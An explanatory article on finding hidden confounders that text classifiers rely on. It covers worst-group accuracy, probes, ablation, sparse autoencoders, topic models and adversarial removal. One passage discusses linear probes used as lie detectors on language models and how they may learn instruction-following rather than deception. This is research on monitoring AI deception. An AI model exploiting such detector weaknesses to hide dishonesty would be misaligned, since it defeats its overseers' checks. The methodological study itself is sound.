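# Finding hidden confounders that a classifier relies on, beyond word topics

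## What a confounder is and what it means for a classifier to rely on one

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or legitimate mail, positive or negative review, or human-written or machine-written. Developers usually train it on texts that are already correctly labelled, adjusting the program until its answers match the labels. The classifier can learn any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns unrelated to what the developers wanted to detect.

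Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that in one collection of human and ChatGPT texts, the machine texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A detector of machine-written text can do well on such a collection by checking the last character. It will then label a human essay that ends in a full stop as machine-written, and miss a machine text whose final full stop someone has deleted.

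The *target concept* is the property the developers want the classifier to detect, in this case machine authorship. A *confounder* is another property that accompanies the target concept in the training data and that the classifier may use in its place, such as the final full stop. The link between full stop and label is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A developer who suspects the full stop can test for it in minutes. Confounders that nobody suspects are harder to find, and researchers have looked for them in word statistics, in the classifier's errors and in the internal activations of neural networks.

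"Confounder" is a term from causal inference, where it has a narrower meaning: a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome when a researcher is studying the effect of one on the other. *Text and Causal Inference* (Keith, Jensen and O'Connor, 2020) gives the example of smoking and life expectancy. A person's occupation may affect both how likely they are to smoke and how long they live, so simply comparing smokers with non-smokers mixes the effect of smoking with the effect of occupation.

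Because a classifier only predicts, people who work on text classification use the word "confounder" more loosely than people who work on causal inference. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) defines a confounder as a variable that correlates with both the input features and the label. One of the paper's classifiers predicted where Twitter users lived from what they wrote. The confounder was gender, which correlated with both location and the text of the tweets in the training data. Accuracy drops if the correlation between gender and location weakens after training, whether or not gender has any causal influence on where people live.

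Such correlations can arise without any causal link between the confounder and the label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour et al., 2021) describes two ways this happens. The first is a common cause. If people who review books are more upbeat than people who review clothing, and also give more "helpful" votes, then upbeat reviews will tend to have more "helpful" votes. The second is selection. A data set of films with at least 100 reviews may contain only the excellent horror films but nearly all the romantic comedies, and then horror will seem to predict a high rating. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives a medical example in which diagnosis is correlated with hospital and both affect how clinical notes are written, so a classifier trained to predict the diagnosis can learn to recognise the hospital.

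"Spurious" has also drifted from its statistical meaning, which is that a correlation is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, began with 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. The other criteria were whether the correlation was relevant to the task, whether it would generalize to unseen data, whether a human would use it, and whether it might cause harm. A correlation can be spurious by one definition and not by another. Tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, yet a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide what counts as spurious, because using a film's genre to predict a reviewer's opinion may be fine in one application and wrong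 in another. Defining a spurious correlation as one that need not hold outside the training data emphasizes generalization, which has the practical advantage of being measurable.

### What the average score hides

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 texts, half by machines and half by people. In 95% of them, as in training, the text ends with a full stop if a machine wrote it and without one if a person did. A rule that labels a text "machine" if it ends with a full stop, and "human" otherwise, gets 950 right. The same rule would get about 500 right if the full stop were independent of the author, and fewer than that if the correlation were reversed.

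| Texts | Same as training | Independent | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine, full stop | 475 | 250 | 25 |
| Machine, no full stop | 25 | 250 | 475 |
| Human, full stop | 25 | 250 | 475 |
| Human, no full stop | 475 | 250 | 25 |
| Accuracy of the rule | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The rule is the same in all three columns, and it checks for a full stop rather than for authorship itself. We can detect this with *worst-group accuracy*, which is the lowest accuracy in any group when examples are grouped by every combination of label and confounder value. The rule misclassifies every machine text without a full stop, so its worst-group accuracy is zero even where its average accuracy is 95%.

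Many studies report *AUROC* instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5. For the full-stop rule, the AUROC is 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05 in the three columns. A value far below 0.5 is more informative than 0.5 because the classifier consistently ranks negative cases above positive ones.

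Trained classifiers usually learn some of the target concept along with the confounder, so they still get some examples right when the confounder points to the wrong label. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built an image set with the same 95% agreement by pasting waterbirds mostly onto water and landbirds mostly onto land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on new pictures but 60.0% on the worst combination of bird and background. It had classified every training picture correctly, including the rare combinations, so its training scores didn't reveal the problem. They also tested the language model BERT on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, contradictions often contain a negation such as "never" or "nothing". BERT scored 82.5% on average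 and 65.7% on the worst combination of label and negation.

The third column also has a real counterpart. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) inserted the word "honestly" into short texts. The more intense the emotion the classifier had to name, the more often they inserted it. BERT chose the correct emotion out of four 91.4% of the time on similar data, but only 20.3% of the time after they reversed the pattern. Random guessing would have been correct 25% of the time.

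Worst-group accuracy has an obvious catch. Somebody must know the confounder already in order to sort the examples into groups.

### Correlated, encoded, relied on

When people say they have found a hidden confounder, they may mean that a property correlates with the label, that the network encodes it, or that the classifier relies on it. People often confuse these claims, but each requires different evidence.

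Correlation between a property and the label is a fact about the data, so establishing it doesn't require a classifier. One counts how often the two occur together and checks that the association is larger than chance would produce.

A neural network turns a text into lists of numbers, layer by layer, and the list from which a classifier computes its answer is its *representation*. To test whether the representation encodes a property, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the property from the representation. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(w·h + b), where h is the representation, w and b are the weights and constant learned in training, and g converts the sum into a prediction. If the probe succeeds on texts it was not trained on, the representation encodes the property.

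A flexible enough probe can succeed on noise, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, recommends simple probes and a control that trains the same probe on random labels. Subtracting the control accuracy from the real accuracy shows how much of the probe's success comes from the representation. A probe may also succeed by using a correlate of the property, such as word frequency in place of part of speech. A low score does not prove that the property is absent, since the network may store it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

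Probes can also be the classifiers being checked for confounders. Many detectors of lying or deception are linear probes on a language model's activations, and they can pick up confounders like any other classifier.

A classifier relies on a property if its output changes when the property changes and the target concept does not. Veitch and colleagues formalise this using X(z) for the text as it would read if the property had the value z and all else stayed fixed. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* to the property if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, and otherwise it relies on the property. Only one of the two texts exists, so an experimenter has to produce the other by making a *counterfactual edit*, a rewrite meant to change one property and keep the correct label. For the full stop, this takes one keystroke. Changing only the tone of a review is much harder, and a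 clumsy rewrite alters several properties at once. Experimenters can avoid rewriting by using *disambiguating examples*, which are labelled cases where the target and confounder disagree, but someone has to find them.

The experimenter can also intervene on the representation. In *ablation*, they set a feature or a direction to zero and observe how the output changes. If w is the direction a probe found for the property, the edited representation is h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which is h with its component along w removed. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test of this kind because probe accuracy is no evidence for or against the network's use of the information. In its experiments, the network did not always use the properties that were easy to read from a representation.

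A large change in the output after ablating a direction is evidence that the direction matters, provided the ablation did not also remove other concepts. An unchanged output proves little because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may hold the same information in a second place.

A classifier that computes its answer from a representation alone can rely on a property only if the representation carries some information about it. But representations often carry information that the classifier doesn't use. A representation taken from a large language model will encode punctuation, tone, language, subject and much else, and a given classifier may ignore most of it. So if a property correlates with the label and a probe can read it from the representation, the classifier may rely on it, but showing that it does takes further evidence.

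### From single words to obedience

Which tools can find a confounder depends on how visible it is in the text. The simplest tool is a word count, which records how often each word occurs but not the order of the words.

Single-word confounders, such as "never" or "nothing", are the easiest to measure because a word count captures them completely. Short phrases are harder. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) distinguishes single-token shortcuts from those that depend on context and order, and notes that a "3" alone does not indicate a negative review. Counting pairs and triples of words recovers some of what single-word counts miss.

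A *lexical topic* is subject matter that shows in a text's choice of words, so word counts are a good way to detect it. Kumar, Wintner and colleagues (2019), in *Topics to Avoid*, trained a classifier to identify the native language of people writing in English, hoping it would learn from their style. The words most typical of Finnish authors included "Helsinki", "sauna" and "Nokia". When they masked the top 20 such words at test time, accuracy across ten languages fell from 52.5% to 32.8%. Because changing the input made the answers worse, this is evidence that the classifier relied on those words, beyond their correlation with native language in the corpus.

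Counts of words and punctuation marks capture a text's length but only some of its format. The counts add up to the length, so a classifier can use length without being given it separately. They don't show whether the text ends in a full stop, because a text with twelve full stops has the same count wherever they appear. Line breaks and bullet points are lost if the software discards them when it splits the text into words.

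Word counts capture style only in part. They include function words such as "the" and "of", as well as contractions, which reflect how a person writes, but they lose most sentence structure because it depends mostly on word order. Zhou and colleagues built confounders by contrasting formal with casual language, and imitations of Shakespeare with imitations of Hemingway. Word counts would easily pick up "hark" and "dost" in the Shakespeare imitations. Another of their confounders would be harder to detect, because it uses beer reviews that praise the aroma whenever the rating for mouthfeel, the actual target, is high. The counts include the words of praise but don't show which part of the beer they describe.

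Some confounders need not appear in the text at all. Compliance with an instruction is an important example because of how researchers train some lie detectors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the usual method. Researchers present the same factual statement as a language model's response twice, once after a system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) that asks for honesty and once after one that asks for dishonesty. They then train a linear probe on the activations over the statement to predict which prompt came before it. Because the statement is the same in both cases, word counts of the response contain no information about the label, and the probe learns from differences in the activations.

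It is less clear what this classifier has learned, because the label records the instruction, while the developers care about lying. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the rate at which the two agree as ½[(1 − a) + b], where a is how often the model lies under the honest instruction and b is how often it lies under the deceptive one. This assumes that both instructions are equally common and that obeying the deceptive one means answering falsely. A model that never lies under the honest instruction and lies nine times in ten under the deceptive one gives 95%, the same agreement as in the full-stop example. Perfect obedience gives 100%. The name of the target can also be confusing. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a test of eight published probes, notes that some probes presented by their developers as deception probes in effect have the training signal of a lie detector.

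### Listing what a representation contains

A probe can only detect a property that somebody has named and labelled, but a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a small network whose encoder turns a representation h into a much longer list of numbers z, and whose decoder reconstructs an approximation ĥ from z. Training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures the squared error between h and ĥ. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which pushes most entries of z to zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest entries of z.

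Sparsity can make the result readable. A language model may represent a vast number of concepts, but any one passage involves few of them, so training a network to describe each passage with a handful of active units can lead each unit to represent one recognisable concept. The autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used had between about 16,000 and a million units. Each unit, called a *dictionary feature*, has its own direction in the representation, so an experimenter can run the ablation test on it by setting it to zero.

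Nobody can read a million features by hand, so researchers have a language model write an *automatic description* of each. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) outlines the basic procedure. Researchers show the model texts that activate the feature strongly and texts that do not, and ask it to name what the first set has in common. To score the description, a language model marks whether further texts contain that concept, and the researchers measure how well the marks match the feature's activity. One feature listed in the paper, from speeches in the US Congress, has the description "Criticizes inaction or lack of progress by Congress". One of the passages that activates it complains of throwing more money at a problem "to kind of kick the can", and contains no word for inaction.

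## Why labelled data alone cannot tell the target from a confounder

In the full-stop example, 5% of the training texts broke the pattern. Suppose instead that every machine text ended in a full stop and no human text did. The data would then lack two of the four combinations of author and punctuation. A rule that checks for a full stop and a rule that detects machine authorship would agree on every training text, so they would have the same accuracy and AUROC. More texts from the same source, including a test set, would lack the same two combinations.

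*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives the example of a dataset in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that sorts by animal and one that sorts by background would both label every picture correctly. A labelled picture of a cow in the desert would distinguish the two. Training data for lie detectors lacks such examples if the model obeys every instruction to be honest or to lie, because a classifier could then label everything correctly by detecting the instruction instead of the lie.

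The argument assumes that the two properties agree on every training case and that fit to the labels is the only basis for choosing between the rules. The second assumption is false for real networks, which do learn one rule or a mixture of the two. But their inductive biases then determine the choice, and these may not favour the rule the developers prefer.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested which of two properties RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, relies on when both fit the labels. In one of their 20 tasks, the positive training sentences had a grammatical property, a main verb ending in "-ing", and a surface property, "the" coming before "a". The negative sentences had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two. Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on little text could learn the grammatical property when only it fitted the labels,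 but they relied on the surface property when both did. The version pretrained on about 30 billion words relied on the grammatical property with some regularity.

### What a few disambiguating examples change

One correctly labelled example from an empty cell shows that the full-stop rule is not exactly right. But a network can fit that example and still use the rule on others, as Sagawa and colleagues' waterbird network did with its rare training pictures. Warstadt and colleagues replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with disambiguating ones. The RoBERTa model pretrained on the most text needed few or none of these to classify by grammar, and the versions pretrained on less text generally needed more.

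LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a small network can get almost all the exceptions wrong. Their inputs are strings of d values, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two values differ. A third value, x₃, equals the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The network learns x₃ first because x₃ predicts the label on its own, while x₁ and x₂ do so only together. If λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the examples where x₃ equals the label and to 0 on the rest. This happens even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the target if x₃ were absent. The theorem covers only a vanishing share of exceptions. For a constant share, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the target too, but keeps the shortcut.

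Larger models have the same problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compares three sizes of the language model Tülu 3, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, trained on the same example conversations. All three learned accidental patterns, such as leaving out the usual introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model was the most consistently affected, but there was no clear trend with size.

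A few labels help much more if developers collect them for examples on which the candidate rules disagree. Lee and colleagues trained a network with two outputs, both of which had to fit the labelled data. They also pushed the two sets of predictions towards statistical independence on unlabelled pictures, which included combinations missing from the labelled data. Rewarding disagreement would not have been enough, because a rule and its exact opposite always disagree but use the same property. They then asked for labels on the pictures where the outputs differed most, and kept the output that did better. On a version of the waterbird data where the background always matched the bird type in the labelled pictures, four such labels gave better worst-group accuracy than two other methods achieved with 128. The method required unlabelled pictures in which the background varied, but nobody had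 to identify the background as a confounder.

All this assumes that the label follows the target without error. If it doesn't, the data can be ambiguous even with all four cells filled. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example with two properties, A and B, and data pooled from two sources. In the pooled data, A matches the label 75% of the time and B matches it 85% of the time. Two different processes could have produced those figures:

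| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If A determines the label, with errors* | | | |
| A matches the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| B matches the label | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| *If B determines the label, with errors* | | | |
| A matches the label | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| B matches the label | 85% | 85% | 85% |

In both processes, A and B are independent once the label is known, so the pooled data are identical, with the same share of cases in each cell. For example, A and B both match the label in 63.75% of cases under either process. Lin and colleagues prove that data pooled in this way always have such a rival explanation. They also built both versions from coloured handwritten digits. A method that infers the sources from a first classifier's behaviour reached 67.2% accuracy on reversed test data when shape was the target, but only 17.8% when colour was. A method given the true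 sources reached 66.4% for shape and 84.7% for colour.

Knowing which source each example came from can distinguish the target from a confounder, because only the target's link to the label stays fixed across sources. The sources must differ for this to work. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) show that if the confounder behaves the same way in every source, even unlimited data may not identify the target. In one of their models, the amount of data needed grows as 1/γ², where γ measures how much the sources differ, so a few very different sources can be more useful than many similar ones. They also construct cases where an exhaustive search would find the target from a reasonable amount of data but, under a computational hardness assumption, no fast algorithm would.

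### Separating properties without labels

Another approach is to separate the properties that vary across the texts without using the labels, then check which of them accompany the label. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this separation is impossible without further assumptions. Their proof assumes that two or more statistically independent hidden factors generate the data, that the learner sees only the data, and that nothing restricts how the factors produce it. Infinitely many other sets of factors could then generate exactly the same data, with each new factor depending on all the old ones. Formally, if z has density p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ), there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, while ∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for every i and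 j.

In the simplest case, formality and enthusiasm vary independently across reviews, and each follows the same bell curve centred on zero. Then (formality + enthusiasm)/√2 and (formality − enthusiasm)/√2 are also independent and follow that curve. Nothing in the reviews shows which pair is the real properties and which is a pair of mixtures. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image data sets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

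The theorem does not rule out methods that assume more about the data. A sparse autoencoder, for example, assumes that each concept has a fixed direction in the representation and that any one text involves few concepts. It penalises the sum of the absolute values of a text's coordinates. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions and never occur in the same text. A text with the first concept has coordinates (1, 0) and a penalty of 1. In coordinates that mix the two concepts equally, the same text is about (0.71, 0.71) and has a penalty of 1.41. Minimising the penalty therefore selects the original directions over the mixed ones.

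The assumption suits properties that most texts lack, such as a mention of Helsinki, better than properties that every text has, such as length and some degree of formality. The penalty also favours merging concepts that always occur together. A text with both concepts has coordinates (1, 1) and a penalty of 2, whereas a single unit pointing halfway between the two directions represents it with a penalty of 1.41. An autoencoder trained only on data with two empty cells may therefore use a single unit for both machine authorship and the full stop. Training it on a much broader collection of texts, where each occurs without the other, can avoid this. Even then, the autoencoder produces a list of properties without identifying the one that the developers meant.

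### Whether a single word should predict the label

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) would make that mark unnecessary by treating every simple correlation as spurious. Its premise is that the meaning of a text depends on how its parts combine. "Amazing" can appear in a negative review, through negation or sarcasm, so a competent reader would not decide on that word alone. The paper concludes that if a task is meant to test or teach language understanding, no single feature should carry information about the label. It calls a task with this property a *competency problem*, which for two labels requires p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ.

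Real data sets will almost never meet this condition. Suppose the people assembling a balanced data set discard a share r of the negative examples containing "amazing". Of the remaining examples with the word, a fraction 1/(2 − r) are then positive, which is 52.6% if r is 0.1. The standard test statistic for this bias is about 0.5 with 100 such examples, too small to distinguish from chance, but about 5.3 with 10,000, far beyond chance. This kind of bias is therefore detectable in more words as a data set grows, and collecting more data in the same way never removes it.

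Gardner and colleagues allow exceptions. They accept that, in deciding whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun, "of" after "have" nearly always determines the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object more broadly. They consider a training set of four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, yet a model can memorise the pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing the pairs as well would leave nothing to learn, and in general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal. They also think some of these correlations are worth learning. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation can reasonably assume this.

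Word counts can show that a word predicts the label, but not whether changing the word would change the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example of a review collection whose reviewers happen to like pizza, so "pizza" and "amazing" both predict a positive label. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" leaves the sentiment the same, whereas changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. The correlation between "amazing" and praise is a poor test of linguistic competence, but it is likely to hold in new reviews, so relying on it seems reasonable for a classifier meant for practical use. A word can also affect the label without predicting it. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, its presence is uninformative, but adding "not" to a sentence can still flip the label.

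### Invariance and the direction of causation

The pizza case can be described using counterfactual invariance to an unwanted property Z, which means that a classifier's prediction would stay the same if Z were different. Testing this directly requires versions of a text that nobody wrote, so Veitch and colleagues derived a consequence that an analyst can check in ordinary data. That consequence depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

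With star ratings, the reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text. If a classifier ignores a film's genre, its predictions should be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating, f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. With "helpful" votes, the text comes first, because people vote after reading it. If the type of product influences both a review's tone and its votes, the predictions of a classifier that ignores tone should be independent of tone across all reviews, f(X) ⊥ Z.

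An analyst who uses the wrong check can reject a perfect classifier. Suppose 80% of the comedies in a collection have good ratings and 40% of the horror films do. A classifier that got every rating right would predict "good" twice as often for comedies, so it would pass the first check but fail the second. The analyst has to use knowledge of how the data arose to decide which check applies. Keith and colleagues make a similar point about causal diagrams, where only the direction of the arrows distinguishes a confounder from a *mediator*, through which the treatment acts, or a *collider*, which treatment and outcome both influence.

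Passing the right check is necessary for invariance but doesn't prove it. The definition also doesn't specify which property should be Z. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which really are more helpful, so even tone may have some relevance to the votes.

### Negation and style

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two kinds of feature that researchers call spurious. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to a text with a different label would produce the label in question. In the notation of the paper, averaged over contexts,

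PN = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ) ≠ y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Y = y)

PS = P(Y(Xᵢ = xᵢ) = y | Xᵢ ≠ xᵢ, Y ≠ y)

A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to the sentiment. In an inference task, negation is often necessary for the label but seldom sufficient. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence saying that the differential compounds to a hefty sum over time, and removing "not" removes the contradiction. But many sentences containing "not" don't contradict the sentence they are paired with.

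A classifier whose answers did not depend on negation would therefore be a bad one. The developers want to rule out a classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever "not" appears. Deleting the word is a poor test for this, because the correct answer often changes too. The experimenter has to keep "not" and change the rest of the sentence, which creates new problems. Joshi and colleagues show this with another necessary feature, the overlap in words between the two sentences. On pairs with high overlap where the second sentence does not follow from the first, RoBERTa scored 56.2% in a purpose-built test and 93.6% in ordinary data. The purpose-built pairs used constructions that were rare in training, such as certain passives, so unfamiliar grammar may explain part of the gap.

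The distinction also matters when reading an ablation, because a drop in accuracy may mean that the classifier has lost something it was right to use. When Joshi and colleagues removed information about word overlap from RoBERTa's representation, accuracy on the task fell sharply. Removing information about a double exclamation mark, which they had planted in the data as an irrelevant cue, made little difference.

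A stylistic feature can be part of the target in one task and a confounder in another. Finnish has no articles, so a missing "the" is useful evidence for a native-language classifier, which is meant to learn from style. The same omission should not affect whether a sentiment classifier rates a review as favourable. If the number of articles correlated with the label in both tasks, the rule that no single feature should be informative would flag it in both, although Gardner and colleagues intended that rule only for language understanding. Counterfactual invariance to style is a sensible requirement for sentiment analysis, but it would make the native-language classifier useless. Necessity and sufficiency also fit the native-language task poorly. Restoring the missing articles does not change the author's native language, so, read literally, no feature of the text is necessary for the label.

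Automatic methods also have to decide which attributes are confounders and which are part of the target. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) first counts any attribute that shifts the probability of a label as spurious, then discards those that cover too much of a class as "definitional". It then edits texts to see which of the remaining attributes a classifier uses, and on sentiment it found none. The cutoff is practical, but how common an attribute is within a class doesn't determine whether the developers want the classifier to use it.

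Whether the word "Helsinki" is a confounder depends on what the classifier is for. A linguist studying how Finnish shapes people's English would call it one, because it carries no information about grammar or style. An investigator trying to work out where an anonymous author comes from might want the classifier to use it. A search can identify "Helsinki" as a candidate and an experiment can show that the classifier relies on it, but the two users would still disagree about whether to remove it.

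## Word statistics and topic models

The simplest way to find a word like "Helsinki" is to compare how often each word occurs under each label, but raw counts and percentages are poor guides. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn showed this in *Fightin' Words* (2008) using US Senate speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. When they ranked words by the difference in their share of each party's speech, "to" was the most Democratic word and "the" the most Republican, because words this common differ noticeably in share by chance. Ratios instead overrate rare words. The odds of a Republican using "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for variants of "baby", and any word that only one party used had an infinite ratio.

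Monroe and colleagues correct for both problems with a score called the log-odds ratio with a Dirichlet prior. They add some imaginary occurrences to each word's count, then divide the log-odds ratio by its standard error. For a word in groups i and j,

δ = log[(yᵢ + a) / (nᵢ + A − yᵢ − a)] − log[(yⱼ + a) / (nⱼ + A − yⱼ − a)]

s² ≈ 1/(yᵢ + a) + 1/(yⱼ + a)

z = δ/s

Here y is the number of times a group uses the word, and n is the group's total word count. A is the number of imaginary words added to each group, and a is how many of them are the word in question, which depends on the word's frequency in a background collection. The imaginary words are the Dirichlet prior, an assumption that both groups use words at the background rate until the data show otherwise.

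Suppose Finnish authors and all other authors have each written 100,000 words. Let A be 10,000 and let the background be the two groups combined.

| Word | Finnish authors | Others | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,150 | 5,000 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| sauna | 40 | 4 | 1.92 | 4.5 |
| kayak | 3 | 0 | 3.04 | 1.2 |

"The" has the largest difference in counts and "kayak" the largest log-odds ratio, but only "sauna" has a z-score above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

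Many analysts avoid the problem with common words by deleting a fixed list of them, such as "the", "of" and "her". Monroe and colleagues object that "her" almost certainly has political content in a debate about abortion. Deleting common words would do even more harm to a native-language classifier, because articles and prepositions are among the best evidence of a writer's first language.

### Latent Dirichlet allocation

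Log-odds scoring treats each word separately, so "Helsinki", "sauna" and "Nokia" appear as three findings. A topic model groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. The standard one is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). LDA defines a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and assumes that a simple random process produced every document:

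1. Choose the document's length, N.
2. Choose the document's topic proportions θ from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one.
3. For each of the N words, choose a topic z according to θ, then choose a word w from that topic's probabilities β.

The joint probability of the proportions, topics and words is

p(θ, z, w | α, β) = p(θ | α) ∏ p(zₙ | θ) p(wₙ | zₙ, β)

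where α sets the shape of the Dirichlet distribution.

If a document is 70% about Finland and 30% about football, and "sauna" has probability 0.02 in the first topic and 0.0001 in the second, then the probability that any given word of the document is "sauna" is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.0001, or about 0.014. When "sauna" does occur, the probability that it came from the Finland topic is 99.8%. If "the" has probability 0.05 in both topics, the probability that an occurrence of "the" came from the Finland topic is still 70%.

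The analyst has only the words, so fitting the model means searching for topics and proportions that make the observed documents probable. Fitting uses no labels, so the analyst must then check which topics correlate with the label. If the Finland topic makes up 12% of the average post by a Finnish author and 1% of the average post by other authors, it is a candidate confounder.

Any habit that makes certain words occur together, such as swearing or legal phrasing, can become a topic in a topic model, so a topic doesn't have to be a subject. Blei and colleagues say they use the word "topic" for its intuitive appeal and claim only that these variables are useful for describing sets of words.

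### Place names in Reddit posts

Kumar and colleagues searched for unknown confounders and tried to remove them. They trained their native-language classifier on about 260,000 Reddit posts from forums about Europe, with equal numbers from speakers of ten languages. They then tested it on 32,000 other posts from the same forums and 32,000 from unrelated ones. Accuracy was 52.5% on the European forums and 25.7% on the others, compared with 10% for guessing.

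To find out why, they computed log-odds scores for each language. Almost all of the top words were place names, nationalities and politicians. The French list included "paris", "sarkozy" and "macron", and the Greek one "athens" and "syriza". They then replaced the top 20 words in the test posts with a blank token, without retraining the classifier. This caused the drop to 32.8% mentioned earlier, which was on the European forums. Masking the top 200 words cut accuracy on those forums to 28.5%. On the other forums, masking the top 20 cut it from 25.7% to 21.0%.

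The masking test is more direct evidence of reliance than the drop in accuracy between forums, which might have other causes, such as shorter posts or more fluent writers. But it can exaggerate the reliance, because the classifier had never seen posts full of blanks. When the researchers also masked the top 20 words in training, accuracy on masked posts from the European forums was 38.7%. So the classifier could recover about 6 of the 20 percentage points lost in the original test by using the remaining words.

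Kumar and colleagues next needed to express the confounder as a number for each post, so that they could train a network to ignore it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label y given a text x is proportional to p(y) p(x | y). If the words are independent once the label is known, p(x | y) is the product of the probabilities of the individual words. With equally common labels, p(y) is the same for all of them and drops out:

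p(y | x) ∝ ∏ p(wᵢ | y)

The word probabilities come from the log-odds scores. The function σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, which is then divided by the total over the vocabulary. This gives each post a distribution t, with one "topic" per label.

Suppose there are two labels, Finnish and Greek, and a vocabulary of three words. "Sauna" scores 3 for Finnish and −3 for Greek, "athens" scores the reverse, and "the" scores zero for both. Since σ(3) is 0.95 and σ(−3) is 0.05, the post "the sauna" gets a t of 95% Finnish and 5% Greek. Adding a second "sauna" raises the Finnish share to 99.8%. A post that contains "sauna" and "athens" once each gets 50% for each label.

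This calculation is a form of naive Bayes text classification, so the method treats a prediction of the label from single words as the confounder. That prediction uses any word that predicts the label, whether or not the word relates to the subject matter.

### Adversarial removal

The network has three parts. An encoder h turns the post into a representation, a classifier c predicts the native language from it, and an *adversary* tries to predict t from the same representation. If no adversary could predict t, the representation would contain no usable information about the confounder. Training alternates between two goals:

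adversary: minimise CE(adv(h(x)), t)

encoder and classifier: minimise CE(c(h(x)), y) + CE(adv(h(x)), U)

CE is cross-entropy, which is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the desired ones. U gives every topic the same probability. Kumar and colleagues first trained the encoder and classifier on the labels alone. They then froze the encoder and trained the adversary to recover t, a stage they call topic training. In the next stage, topic forgetting, they froze the adversary and trained the encoder and classifier to predict the language while pushing the adversary's output towards U. They repeated the last two stages many times.

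After each round of forgetting, the adversary's output was uniform, but once retrained, the adversary recovered the topics accurately. The encoder had kept the topic information and represented it differently. The words that mattered most to the classifier were also the same before and after forgetting.

Suppose the encoder stores the topic along one direction of the representation, and the adversary has learned to predict the topic from that direction. If the encoder moves the information to another direction, the frozen adversary becomes useless, but the classifier, which trains alongside the encoder, can learn to use the new direction. An adversary's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone. Training a new adversary on the finished representation is a more informative test.

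In response, Kumar and colleagues kept a pool of adversaries. Each round of topic training added a new adversary, trained from random weights, and each forgetting step used one drawn at random from the pool. The encoder therefore had to hide the topics from all the earlier adversaries as well as the latest, which left it fewer ways to encode them.

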